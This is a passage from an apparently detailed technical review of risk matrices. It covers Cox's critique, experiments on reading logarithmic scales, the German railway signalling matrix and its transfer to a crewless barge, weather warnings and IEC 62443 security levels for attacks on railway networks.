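Thomas and colleagues also calculate a "lie factor", which compares how much the real quantity grows from class to class with how much the class number grows. They report values up to 5,935 but also write that none of the 30 papers gave enough information to calculate the factor, so the figures deserve little weight. A logarithmic scale always has a high lie factor, which is a fault only if readers mistake the scale for a linear one.

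The rule violations are well documented, but the review examined published examples, not outcomes, so it is unknown whether they led any oil company to a worse decision. Thomas and colleagues reasonably reply that they know of no published evidence that matrices improve decisions either, and Cox made a similar complaint in 2008.

### How people read the scales

Readers often mistake a logarithmic scale for a linear one. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomized online experiments with 2,699 people in Britain, using hypothetical flood risks. Each step on the likelihood axis stood for a fivefold increase, as in the country's National Risk Register. In the main test, participants answered 18 questions that required them to compare risks, for example to judge which of two measures had reduced a likelihood more.

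The first experiment, with 1,426 participants, compared three shapes of matrix with a short text. People who saw a standard matrix got 7.60 questions right on average, and those who read the text got 7.21, a difference that could easily be chance. People who saw a "logarithmic" matrix, whose cells grew larger towards the top right, averaged 7.75, a statistically significant but very small advantage over the text.

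In the second experiment, with 1,273 participants, the labels on the axes made a much larger difference. One group saw classes numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Both groups had read that each level was five times the previous one. The first group averaged 7.61 correct answers, and the second averaged 10.39. The second group's advantage remained after the researchers removed the questions that people could answer just by reading its labels.

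This is good evidence that changing the labels is an easy way to improve a matrix. The new labels also make multiplication less harmful, because the product of two such labels grows in proportion to the risk, provided both scales rise by constant factors. But even with the better labels, people got about four questions in ten wrong, with only one or two risks on the page. Most participants had no experience with matrices, and Sutherland and colleagues caution that experienced users may react differently to an unfamiliar design. They also note that a label such as 625 can make a rough estimate look exact.

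Colours cause a separate problem. A leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group behind these experiments, reports that people preferred measures that moved a risk from one colour to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to show this preference, and they are also the most likely to work with matrices. The centre advises against colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade. The preference makes Cox's errors more harmful, because the borders between colours do not follow lines of equal risk. Someone may choose a small reduction that moves a risk from red to yellow over a larger one that leaves it in red.

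### What defenders of the matrix can say

Vatanpour and colleagues discuss a 2012 paper in which Levine proposed logarithmic axes to remedy range compression. This is the most useful of the replies. On logarithmic axes, the curves of equal risk become straight diagonals. Because these lines still slope, a red cell still cannot touch a green one, but the errors now have a known size.

If each class on both axes covers a factor of ten, each cell covers a factor of 100 in risk, which is why the Ministry of Defence calls the matrix a coarse tool. If a cell runs from 1 to 100 in some unit, the next one up or to the right runs from 10 to 1,000, and a cell two steps away starts at 100, so cells two steps apart do not overlap. A single diagonal band of yellow cells is therefore enough to keep red and green apart, and the matrix can never rate one hazard above another that has more than ten times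 its risk. With steps of √10 on both axes, the worst ranking error would be a factor of about 3, which is easy to accept given the uncertainty of a full quantitative analysis.

Logarithmic axes also remove Cox's restriction to a single colouring, because that result depends on classes that reach down to zero. Adding a class such as "less than once in a million years" brings the restriction back. An open class at the top, such as "more than 20 million dollars", brings back unlimited range compression. No choice of axes helps much if severe hazards are rarer in proportion to their severity. All the hazards then lie close to one diagonal and have similar risks, and their ratings differ mainly because of rounding. Levine concluded that for negatively correlated hazards matrices are "often uninformative and occasionally misleading".

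Defined class limits are a weaker defence. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends matrices while accepting much of the criticism, offers this defence. In a related critique, he objects that a poorly defined matrix, separated from the inputs people use with it, does not reflect real-world results. This is a reasonable answer to the oil papers that defined "frequent" differently, but not to Cox's lemmas, which already assume exact class limits and inputs. Definitions may not settle what people mean by a word, either. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were given a guideline that "very likely" meant a probability above 0.9, and still assigned the phrase values from 0.43 to 0.99.

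Many defenders fall back on the smaller claim that matrices are only for screening or discussion, which are very different uses. Talbot writes that the discussion a matrix provokes is sometimes more useful than the rating, and that a matrix helps keep a workshop on track. Even Thomas and colleagues grant that anything that gets people talking about risks will help. Cox's results do not affect the use of matrices for discussion, because discussion does not depend on how the matrix ranks the hazards.

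Screening depends on correct ranking. A team that sets aside all "low" hazards in the two-by-two example would discard the largest risks on its list. Screening is safe only if the matrix satisfies weak consistency and the team discards only hazards rated green. Some organizations use matrices for more than deciding what to discuss. Weather services, for instance, use them to set public warning levels, and Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, mention potentially perverse outcomes.

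Krisper would replace matrices with simulation. Analysts would estimate a range for each quantity, simulate the combinations, and compare the resulting distribution of losses with the loss they are prepared to accept. This avoids class borders and keeps the uncertainty visible. He concedes that overlooking a cause of risk spoils a quantitative analysis too. His method is clearly better when there are data for the ranges. If the ranges are guesses, its main advantage is that it shows openly how wide they are, which is of some use but takes more work than a matrix.

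### The railway matrix under Cox's test

The Risk Score Matrix already includes two of these remedies, logarithmic axes and numerical limits. Applying Cox's test means treating each row as a band that runs from the rate on its label down to the next lower rate. A class D cell then covers a factor of ten in harm and √10 in rate, or about 32 in risk. Class C is equally wide, class B covers a factor of only about 6, and class E has no upper limit.

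The matrix has two regions, tolerable and intolerable, which touch all along the line between them. By Cox's lemma it must fail weak consistency, and examples are easy to find. None of these hazards has any barriers:

| Typical harm | Hazard rate per hour | Expected harm, FWI per hour | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 FWI (class D) | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | intolerable |
| 1.9 FWI (class D) | 10⁻⁸ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ | tolerable |
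| 500 FWI (class E) | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | tolerable |

The hazard rated intolerable causes the least expected harm. The 1.9 FWI accident causes about three times as much and the 500 FWI accident about 80 times as much, but both are rated tolerable.

Making the cells at the limit a third class, between those below it and those above it, does not quite repair this when rows are bands. The limit drops two rows from one severity class to the next, so with only one limit cell per column, some cells below the limit still touch cells above it. In the row for 3 × 10⁻⁸, for example, the class C cell is below its limit and the adjacent class D cell is above its limit. A class C hazard with 0.19 FWI at 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour causes 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ FWI per hour. A class D hazard with 0.2 FWI at 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour causes only 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ FWI per hour but is rated worse.

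The overlap is never more than a factor of √10, and it disappears if the third class is widened to include the cell above each limit. Every hazard below the widened class then causes less than 6.3 × 10⁻⁹ FWI per hour, and every hazard above it causes more. Betweenness still fails because some cells below the widened class touch cells above it at a corner.

The rows can also stand for nine separate rates instead of bands, which is closer to how the method works, since it only assigns rates from that list. Treating the limit cells alone as a third class is then enough for the matrix to satisfy weak consistency, with the same dividing value of 6.3 × 10⁻⁹. The test has to leave out class A, because it has no limit and a sufficiently frequent light injury could exceed any value. This is a good result for the choice of classes, but it has little practical effect, because the real matrix counts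 the limit cells as tolerable and a supplier who wants to avoid unnecessary cost will build equipment that falls in them.

A better defence is that the railway matrix sets a limit for one function at a time and does not rank hazards. The switch and the level crossing both have to meet their limits, so nobody decides which to deal with first. The negative correlation between rate and severity is harmless here and is intended, since the method aims to make severe hazards rare. The spread of 32 also shrinks if the equipment just meets its limit, because the height of the row no longer matters and two class D functions can differ only by the factor of ten in harm.

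This defence works for approving a single function. It is less convincing for a whole railway, because a stricter SIL costs money, so each requirement also affects where money is spent. Two functions in class D require the same effort even if the failure of one would do ten times the harm of the other. Cox's objection that categories are a poor basis for allocating resources applies to this spending, though less strongly, because the law requires the railway to control each hazard anyway.

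The defence fails if someone uses the verdicts to set priorities. Suppose a railway has two old installations, with the 0.2 FWI and 1.9 FWI hazards from the table, and can replace only one this year. The matrix ranks the first higher because its hazard is intolerable, and the railway may be legally obliged to act on it. But replacing the second would prevent about three times as much harm, if the new equipment is much more reliable in both cases. The railway can see this only by multiplying each hazard's actual failure rate by its actual FWI value.

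## What must be re-derived for a hazard outside the railway

Braband writes that his approach "can easily be generalized to other legal frameworks and other application domains". This is true of how he builds the matrix, because the steps of √10, added points and calibration do not depend on trains. But the reference unit, severity scale, acceptance limit, list of functions, barrier scores and the operator who keeps the barriers working all come from the railway, and each needs a replacement for a different hazard. Braband does not try this on a non-railway example. He also calls the method "dedicated to a very particular purpose" and says it is not meant for daily operations or missions.

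Nobody else seems to have published a trial of the part 103 matrix on a hazard outside the railway either. Web searches in German and English, covering road vehicles, cableways, ships, maglev trains and medical devices, found no such use. This is weak evidence, since companies rarely publish their hazard analyses. But such a use would also fall outside the scope of the pre-standard, which DIN (2020) limits to railway signalling functions.

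### Rates per hour and the size of the fleet

The railway counts failures per operating hour and per switch or level crossing. A limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour sounds like a fixed level of safety, but the number of accidents also depends on how many units there are and how long they run:

events per year = rate per hour × number of units × operating hours per unit per year

For units that run continuously, at 10⁻⁹ per hour:

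| Units | Events per year | One event in about |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 11 years |
| 1 million | 8.8 | 6 weeks |
| 10 million | 88 | 4 days |

If each event kills five people, the typical value for class E, ten million units kill about 440 people a year. To keep the total the same as for the 10,000 units, the limit would have to be 10⁻¹² per hour, or one failure in 114 million years. The lowest rate on the SIL scale is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is 1,000 times higher. The total also depends on operating time, so ten million cars that each run for an hour a day would cause about four events a year instead of 88.

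A limit per unit is still a reasonable way to protect the individual user, whose risk does not grow when other people buy the same product. A thousand times as many units presumably also do a thousand times as much useful work. The trouble is that nobody has decided whether the total is acceptable. On a railway this matters less, because the number of switches changes slowly and the infrastructure manager knows what it is. A manufacturer who sells to the public may see a fleet grow a thousandfold after approval. (With a software service that answers millions of people at once, it is not even clear what a unit is.)

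One remedy is to limit the size of the fleet. The European Commission (2026), in the preamble to a regulation on driverless vehicles, describes a small-series scheme that has let such vehicles onto the EU market since 2022, capped at 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. At 10⁻⁹ events per vehicle-hour, 1,500 vehicles running around the clock would cause one event in about 76 years. But the cap applies to each year and each type, so the total number on the road can keep growing.

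The other remedy is to choose a tolerable total first and divide it by the expected number of operating hours. This requires a sales forecast, and someone has to repeat the calculation if the forecast is wrong.

### What counts as harm

The railway's weights for deaths and injuries are probably the easiest part to transfer. *A methodology to define risk matrices* (Bolbot, Theotokatos and colleagues, 2022) developed a matrix for a crewless barge using the same ratios, taken from International Maritime Organization (IMO) guidelines.

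A ship can also do serious harm without hurting anyone. On the railway scale, a barge that spilled 50 tonnes of oil and injured nobody would be in class A, which has no safety requirement. Bolbot and colleagues therefore put a spill of 10 to 100 tonnes and a financial loss of about eight million dollars in the same class as a death. They calculated the financial figure from what the IMO considers worth spending to avert a death, adjusted for inflation. They took the spill figures from existing guidelines and set the equivalents for other environmental damage and for damage to reputation by comparison with earlier matrices.

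Class E in the railway matrix can be open-ended because one or two trains carry a limited number of people. That limit does not apply to a dam above a town. If the dam's failure would kill 5,000 people, the railway matrix would still allow a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the same as for a derailment that kills five, although the expected harm would be a thousand times as large.

### Whose limit is it?

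The EU limit behind the railway matrix covers only technical systems. The European Commission renamed it a "design target" in 2015, saying it wanted to separate the acceptance of technical risks from the acceptance of operational risks and of the railway's overall risk. Other industries have their own criteria. For example, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has separate technical guidance on safety targets for driverless road vehicles.

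A designer who keeps the railway value can expose people to more risk than other criteria allow. Suppose the failure of one safety function at a chemical plant would kill one person living next door and nobody else. One death is class D, so the German railway limit is 10⁻⁸ per hour. Over a year of constant exposure, this gives a risk of death of 8.8 × 10⁻⁵. That risk, from a single function, is almost nine times the Belgian criterion of 10⁻⁵ a year that Bolbot and colleagues use for people with no part in an activity.

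The same value causes no such problem at a level crossing, because people spend so little time there. If a motorist spends one minute a day on the crossing, the annual risk falls to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The railway limit does not specify how long each person is exposed, so a new application has to account for exposure time explicitly.

A matrix for a hazard outside the railway may also have to distinguish between groups of people. Bolbot and colleagues allow workers an annual risk of up to 10⁻³, a hundred times the limit for outsiders, because workers benefit directly from the activity. In the railway matrix, one death is class D whether the victim is a track worker, a passenger or a motorist.

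### Functions, barriers and an operator

A limit per function means little without an agreed list of functions, and Braband cautions that mutual recognition will depend on the list as well as on the matrix. He extended a draft standard for rail vehicles to signalling by looking for every interface between the vehicles and other functions. An industry with a similar standard vocabulary could do the same.

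New lists are necessary even within rail transport. In the 2011 edition of part 101, VDE gives urban transit its own system definition and its own calibration, which is for a risk graph instead of a matrix. Ships and medical devices have less in common with railways than urban transit does, so they also need their own definition and calibration.

Barrier scores must be re-derived, though the scale can be kept. One point can represent a factor of √10 in any industry, and Braband notes that other schemes for assessing human reliability could be converted into tables like his. His own tables apply to trained, experienced people. On a crewed barge, a helmsman who notices a steering fault and performs a well-practised action might score four points, which relaxes the limit a hundredfold. On a crewless barge, an operator ashore may be able to intervene, but only over a data link. If the same fault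 has cut the link, this barrier should score no points.

The railway also has an organisation that can monitor its barriers, which many products lack. The maker of a domestic boiler might claim two points because the owner will hear a gas alarm, and so allow ten times as many dangerous failures, even though nobody checks whether the alarm has a working battery. Since Braband requires barriers to be under the operator's control, the sensible rule for such a product is to give no points and use the limit from the matrix unchanged. A shipping company has only partial control, because it can train and supervise its staff ashore but cannot control people in kayaks.

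### Limits for a crewless barge

Two published studies show how people have built matrices for other hazards. Both designs parallel the railway matrix, but neither copies it or uses its numbers.

| | Railway signalling | Crewless barge | Weather warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Failures per operating hour and function | Events per ship and year | Probability within a forecast period |
| Severity | Deaths and weighted injuries | The same, plus spills, money and reputation | Rainfall, river height or similar |
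| Basis of the limits | EU limit for one function | Risk to individuals, and deaths per dollar in the economy | Cost of missed warnings and false alarms |
| Result | Maximum failure rate and SIL | Intolerable, tolerable or negligible | Warning level |

Bolbot and colleagues studied a barge that is 50 metres long, carries 300 tonnes and sails mainly in Belgium and the Netherlands. They considered a future version with nobody on board and a control centre on land. They were mainly concerned about the risk to outsiders, such as people on other vessels. They calculated two limits for the rate of fatal accidents and used the stricter one.

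The first limit protects the individual. The team cautiously assumed that the most exposed outsider meets the barge once a day and spends about 1.7 minutes within its safety zone each time, which adds up to 0.115% of the year. Dividing the Belgian criterion of 10⁻⁵ by this share gives a limit of 8.7 × 10⁻³ fatal accidents per year for the barge.

The limit for society as a whole comes from an IMO method that compares the ship with the rest of the economy. The method allows an activity a number of deaths in proportion to its economic value:

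| Step | Calculation | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in proportion to revenue | 0.2 deaths per billion dollars × $612,000 | 1.22 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Upper end of the tolerable range | × 10 | 1.22 × 10⁻³ |
| Allowance for accidents with up to 30 deaths | × 0.25 | 3.05 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Share of one critical failure | ÷ 10 | 3.05 × 10⁻⁵ |

The 0.2 is close to the EU's number of workplace deaths per billion dollars of economic output. The factor of 0.25 comes from an assumed average of four deaths per fatal accident. Bolbot and colleagues included accidents with up to 30 deaths because of the collision between the *Hableány* and the *Viking Sigyn*, which killed 28 people. Before the last step, the societal limit is already about 29 times as strict as the individual one, so the individual limit has no effect on the result.

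The last step limits the combined risk from all critical failures, which the railway matrix leaves open because it sets a separate limit for each function. Bolbot and colleagues start with a limit for the whole ship and divide it among at most ten critical failures, a number they take from American guidance for small aircraft. They call this assumption an important limitation of the study and want designers to check that there are no more than ten. With 20 failures, each failure's share would be halved, and because the matrix rounds down to whole powers of ten, its limit could become ten times stricter.

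Tying the limit to revenue is harder to defend. A barge that earned ten times as much would be allowed to kill ten times as many people, although a kayaker gains nothing from its earnings. The individual limit would become the stricter one only at about 29 times the revenue. The comparison with national output also makes the barge's limit somewhat too lenient, because revenue includes fuel and everything else the owner buys from others, whereas national output counts only the value each business adds. Still, the method produces a total that someone can examine and dispute, which a borrowed limit of 10⁻⁹ does not.

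The team then compared its matrix with two others from shipping. An earlier analysis had put the failure of the barge's collision avoidance or situation awareness in the class for a single death, and all three matrices give a limit for that failure.

| Source of the matrix | Limit per ship and year | SIL according to Bolbot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bolbot and colleagues | 10⁻⁵ | 3 |
| European Maritime Safety Agency study | 5 × 10⁻³ | 2 |
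| Guidelines from the classification society DNV | 5 × 10⁻² | 1 |

The limits differ by a factor of 5,000, partly because the matrices had different purposes. The DNV matrix is only an example, with no stated area of application, and the agency's matrix was for one system on a crewed ship. Still, a designer who simply picked a maritime matrix from the literature could end up with a limit almost anywhere in this range.

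The SIL in the first row also appears wrong. The team assumed the barge operates autonomously for 70% of the year, or about 6,130 hours. A limit of 10⁻⁵ per year is then 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is SIL 4. According to the study's own conversion, SIL 3 starts at 6 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Even the limit before rounding, 3.05 × 10⁻⁵ per year, falls in SIL 4.

This weakens the study's check on its result. Bolbot and colleagues judged intuitively that SIL 3 was a more reasonable target for these functions than SIL 1 or 2, but their matrix actually requires one level higher. They already worried that the criteria might lead to overdesigned and expensive ships, and recommended finding out whether today's crewed barges would meet the criteria. The correction makes that recommendation more urgent.

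The result is close to the railway's only by coincidence, with the German class D limit about six times the rounded limit for the barge. With a different revenue, a different country or a longer list of failures, the two limits could easily be far apart. Bolbot and colleagues say that their ratings apply to one kind of operation at one point in time.

### Matrices for weather warnings

A weather service cannot make heavy rain less frequent, so it uses a matrix to decide whether to warn the public and how urgently. The UK's Met Office introduced matrices of impact and likelihood for this purpose more than a decade ago. The World Meteorological Organization has since endorsed the approach, and services in Indonesia, South Africa and Barbados use it too. Taggart and Wilke, who work at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, found three faults in the Met Office's design.

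Some cells in the lowest likelihood row of the weather warning matrix are yellow. That row covers every probability below 20%, however small. Since there is always some small chance of severe weather, applying the matrix literally would mean a permanent yellow warning.

The severity classes also appear to exclude one another, so that a forecast of severe rain does not count towards the class for moderate rain. In the following example, a warning requires a probability of at least 10% in one class:

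| Forecast | Moderate | Severe | Extreme | Moderate or worse | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9% | 9% | 9% | 27% | none |
| B | 11% | 0% | 0% | 11% | yellow |

Forecast A is clearly more threatening, but only forecast B leads to a warning. The forecaster also marks just one cell, so the warning may not reflect a small chance of a much worse outcome.

Taggart and Wilke concede that the service works better in practice than its published matrix suggests. Forecasters require some minimum likelihood before they warn, and the software that suggests warnings seems to use thresholds of the "moderate or worse" kind. The faults are mainly in the matrix, so they would matter more to a service that copied it without the unwritten practices.

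The proposed remedy is to nest the classes, so that they mean "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". The forecaster gives a probability for each, and the highest resulting warning level applies. The lowest row and the leftmost column never produce a warning. In an example for Sydney, a 66% chance of more than 100 mm of rain in 24 hours would alone give a yellow warning, but a chance of at least 10% of more than 200 mm raises it to orange.

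The probability thresholds come from the costs of two kinds of mistake:

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed event)

Taggart and Wilke illustrate this with a fictitious town on a river:

| River height | Consequence | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Threshold | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | A low road floods | equal | 50% | yellow |
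| 4 m | The school has to close | 3 times | 25% | orange |
| 6 m | A levee breaks and isolates a third of the town | 4 times | 20% | red |

The railway matrix has no equivalent of a false alarm. A switch detector that fails less often than necessary costs money, but the matrix does not count that as an error. A weather service that warns too often causes needless school closures and may lose the public's trust. Setting only an upper limit, as the railway does, would be wrong for hazards of this kind even with new numbers. The cost ratios are not easy to obtain, though. In the example, the townspeople state them, and Taggart and Wilke call for research on how to elicit them from real communities.

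Weather services, unlike railways, soon find out whether a forecast was right. Taggart and Wilke use this to score forecasters, with penalties that match the thresholds. For the 6 m flood, the penalty is 0.8 points for a miss and 0.2 for a false alarm. They tested the scores in a simulation with one million forecasts of hot weather. A forecaster who followed the thresholds scored 0.0333, where lower is better. Two others with the same information, one who warned too readily and one who warned too reluctantly, scored 0.0350 and 0.0352. A fourth, who followed the thresholds but had much poorer information, scored 0.0984. The scores therefore reward following the matrix, but in this simulation the quality of the forecaster's information affected them far more.

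They also applied the method to Tropical Cyclone Jasper, which brought 370 mm of rain to Cairns on 17 December 2023, a "severe" amount by the local thresholds. A single high-resolution forecast early that day had predicted 57 mm, which would have produced no warning. In a set of 51 forecasts from the same European centre, six exceeded the "extreme" threshold of 415 mm, and the method gave an orange warning. One town on one day proves little about the method's accuracy, but it does show that a single best estimate can miss the possibility of extreme rain.

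Railway analysts could borrow the nested classes, because they too choose a single class for each hazard. At a hypothetical level crossing, every collision causes at least 0.2 FWI, and one in five, perhaps involving a minibus, causes 2 FWI or more. An analyst might well decide that the typical bad outcome is one death, which is class D, with a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour and SIL 3. Checking class E separately gives a stricter limit of 10⁻⁹ ÷ 0.2 = 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which puts the function in SIL 4. For this check, the analyst would need to know how often a collision kills several people, and the railway method was meant to work without that information.

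## Deliberate attacks and the problem of likelihood

The hazards so far have come from failures, mistakes or the weather. An attacker could also break into the network that carries switch reports and make a diverging switch appear straight. The derailment would be the same as with a stuck contact, so it still belongs in class E. The likelihood axis is the problem, because an analyst would have to state how often per hour an attacker will do this.

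Barrier scores are also unreliable for deliberate attacks. Braband's credit for the switch rests partly on an even chance that it is not in the diverging position, but an attacker can wait until it is and a fast train is coming. Two particular switches that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour will practically never give wrong reports in the same hour by chance, but one malicious program could falsify the reports of all 10,000 switches in a network at once.

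### Do attacks have a rate?

Computer security engineers often assess risk much as safety engineers do, with "threat" in place of "hazard" and "likelihood" in place of "probability". In *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, Braband (2017) considers this a mistake for systems on which lives depend.

His first premise is that targeted attacks are not random, because somebody decides to make them and they succeed through systematic flaws in the design or the software. This is true, but it doesn't by itself rule out estimating how often attacks happen. Insurers count burglaries, which are also deliberate. The greater difficulty for the railway is that calculations for barriers and separate functions assume independent failures, and deliberate attacks break that assumption. Signalling engineers already handle software mistakes, which are not random either,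 by requiring a SIL instead of predicting a rate.

Braband also argues that past data can lose their value as soon as a new vulnerability becomes known. This is a problem for railways because, he reports, current contracts usually require support for more than 25 years. Past data are also scarce. His railway example is a report that hackers disrupted signals at a rail company in the American Northwest for two days in December 2011, but he says the details remain unclear.

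However, a judgement about attackers goes out of date too. ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021), a paper from an industry group, points out that nation states' lead over other attackers can shrink over time. An attack that needs a specialist team today may need only a downloaded program in ten years. Such change is therefore a problem for any assessment that nobody repeats, whether or not it contains a probability.

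Braband's remaining premise is that subjective probabilities are acceptable in business decisions but hard to handle when a safety authority has to agree. The railway matrix also contains many subjective judgements, such as the points for an attentive driver, but an assessor can compare those points with figures for human error. If one expert estimates that the attack on the switch will happen once in 10,000 years and another says once in a million years, the assessor has almost nothing to compare their estimates with. I think this is the strongest of his premises, because the railway method depends on outsiders being able to audit it.

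NIST, the American standards institute, takes the opposing view. Its guidance, quoted by Braband, tells analysts to judge the likelihood of a hostile act from the adversary's intent, capability and targeting. For the switch, they would ask who wants to derail trains, who could get into the network, and whether those people are specifically targeting this railway. The international standard ISO 27005 also uses likelihood, although it states that the result depends on a "subjective choice of scale".

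Intent and capability are sensible grounds for setting priorities when a railway knows of 50 possible attacks and can afford to prevent only ten of them this year. The same holds for people who might misuse AI systems. But this ranking, however carefully it is done, does not provide a rate that one could compare with 10⁻⁹ per hour.

### Security levels

IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, has grades that resemble SILs. A *security level* (SL) describes the attacker whom the system should withstand:

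| SL | Protection against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources, knowledge of control systems and moderate motivation |
| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extended resources, knowledge of control systems and high motivation |

Engineers first divide the system into *zones*, whose parts share the same security requirements, and *conduits*, the connections between zones. *Zoning and Conduits for Railways* (2022), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains how to do this. Each zone then gets a level from 1 to 4 in each of seven areas: identifying users, controlling what they may do, system integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and availability. The result is a list of seven numbers, such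 as (4, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 2).

There is no simple conversion between a security level (SL) and a safety integrity level (SIL). The two have some overlap at the bottom of the scale, because a safety system already has to cope with careless users. Braband counts 41 requirements for SL 1 and finds that railway safety standards directly cover more than half. About a quarter are good practice in signalling, and safety cases usually do not address the rest. He proposes SL 1 as the minimum for every safety-related signalling system.

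### The formula in the draft of 2015

The series still lacked an agreed way to get from a risk assessment to an SL. A draft of part 3-2, circulated in August 2015, offered one. The analyst rates likelihood from 1 (remote) to 5 (certain) and impact from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), multiplies the two, and divides by 4, which the draft sets as the tolerable risk. The formula then subtracts a quarter and rounds down:

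SL = whole-number part of (likelihood × impact ÷ 4 − ¼), but at most 4

| Example | Score | Score ÷ 4 | SL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote (1), major (4) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Remote (1), critical (5) | 5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Unlikely (2), major (4) | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Possible (3), moderate (3) | 9 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Likely (4), major (4) | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| Likely (4), critical (5) | 20 | 5 | 4 |

In his 2016 paper, Braband identified four faults in this formula. Nobody had justified the 4. The division treats ranks as quantities, as the risk priority number does. The formula yields one number where the series requires seven, and using that number for all seven areas would often demand far too much confidentiality from equipment that mainly needs integrity. It also makes the SL a measure of risk reduction, although the other parts of the series define it by the type of attacker.

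The conflict over the definition of an SL is the most serious problem, as the switch example shows. Suppose that only a foreign intelligence service could falsify the switch reports, and that the analysts consider this remote. With a critical impact, the score is 5 and the result is SL 1, which protects against carelessness. By definition, keeping out such an attacker requires SL 4. The formula thus lowers the level of protection because capable attackers are rare, even though the lower level would hardly hinder one. If the impact were only major, the result would be SL 0, which means no protection.

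The draft presented the matrix and the formula only as examples, though Braband thought they were clearly intended as a blueprint. The draft failed its vote, and the committee had to start again. Braband attributes the failure mainly to the draft's poor fit with the rest of the series and its theoretical weaknesses. He was one of its critics, so other voters may have had other reasons.

### What the published standard does

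IEC published the final standard in 2020 as *Security for industrial automation and control systems*. It follows nearly the same sequence of steps as the draft. For each zone, the organisation identifies threats and vulnerabilities, rates consequences and likelihood as if there were no countermeasures, and sets a target security level, which may be one number or a list of seven. It then rates the risk again with the countermeasures in place, and adds more until the remaining risk is tolerable or management accepts it.

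Kempinski (2021), in *Risk Assessment Standards for ICS Environments*, explains that the organisation now chooses the method of calculation. Risk matrices appear only in an annex of examples. The unjustified 4 has also gone, but no external limit has replaced it. IEC defines tolerable risk as the level "deemed acceptable to an organization", so a railway and its supplier could follow the same standard and tolerate very different risks. Kempinski also finds that the standard does not deal with uncertainty at all, which is a serious gap when likelihood is the least certain input.

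The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance says the standard sets out what to do but not how to do it, and gives some guidance on how. For the initial assessment, it assumes that the attack succeeds, which is a good way to begin because zones can then be sorted by consequence without guessing about attackers. For the detailed assessment, the alliance gives an example scale with yearly frequencies, from more than once in ten years ("certain") to less than once in 100,000 years ("remote"). It assumes that each additional SL lowers the likelihood about tenfold, just as each SIL stands for a factor of ten.

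Braband regards such risk reduction factors as a fallacy in security, and the example gives little reason to disagree. No industry has 100,000 years of experience with hackers to draw on. The class "likely" covers a factor of 100, while the two classes below it each cover a factor of ten, so one SL may not be enough to move an attack out of "likely". The printed tables also number likelihood in opposite directions. In the scale, 1 is "certain" and 5 is "remote", but the matrix gives its worst ratings to row 5. Anyone who combined them as printed would rate an attack with a fatality "med-low" if it was almost certain and "high" if it was remote.

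### Grading the attacker

German railway engineers tried to do without likelihood. DIN VDE V 0831-104, a pre-standard from 2015 in the same series as the Risk Score Matrix, starts from the attacker. If a zone is not exposed to malicious attacks at all, it gets SL 1. Otherwise the analyst grades the attacker's resources as low, medium or extended and the attacker's know-how as common, system-specific or extended. Braband gives the table for the preliminary level:

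| Know-how | Low resources | Medium resources | Extended resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| System-specific | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Extended | 3 | 4 | 4 |

In the table, extended resources with common know-how give level 4, but extended know-how with low resources gives only level 3, because a rich attacker can hire experts. If several types of attacker are realistic, the highest level applies.

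The analyst may then lower the level by one if the attacker has to come to the site, if the railway could trace and identify the attacker, or if the attack could do little or no harm to safety. The maximum reduction is one level, even if all three conditions apply. The analyst does not score motivation separately, on the assumption that location and traceability already reflect it.

In a hypothetical zone with switch detectors and their trackside cabinets, the railway expects attackers with medium resources and system-specific know-how, such as a group that includes a former signalling technician. The preliminary level is 3. The attackers have to open a cabinet beside the track, so the level drops to SL 2. A camera that would identify them does not lower it further, because the method allows only one reduction. If the railway later connects the cabinets to a maintenance network that outsiders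 can access without leaving a trace, the reduction no longer applies and the zone needs SL 3.

Braband sets confidentiality and availability to 1 by default, because he sees them as having little effect on safety, and gives the other five areas a single shared level. SL 2 then means (2, 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1), and only four of the 16,384 possible lists remain.

This method has three advantages. The table records judgements about combinations and involves no multiplication. The cap on reductions stops analysts from accumulating credits, which barrier points allow. The railway and the safety authority also decide openly which attackers the system must withstand, and an authority can defend that decision more easily than a forecast.

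The method still depends on likelihood, because the analyst has to choose a *realistic* attacker, and ruling out an intelligence service as unrealistic is a judgement about likelihood. The method also makes very little use of severity, since an attack that could kill one person and an attack that could kill 300 get the same level. The reduction for attacks on site also seems generous for a railway. Braband himself writes that physically protecting tens of thousands of kilometres of track would not be economical, so an attacker may be able to simply walk up to a remote cabinet.

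The low default for availability is also questionable. According to Braband, almost all successful attacks so far have interrupted service without endangering trains. But during these interruptions, trains run under fallback procedures, which are less safe than normal operation, so an attacker who forces a whole region into fallback operation for two days has probably raised the risk of an accident.

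### The matrix as a check

Braband reports another criticism, that the approach puts too much weight on the attacker's capability and neglects attack scenarios and other aspects of security. For instance, two zones may face the same attacker while only one of them has a forgotten connection to the office network. In response, he brings the matrix back in a smaller role.

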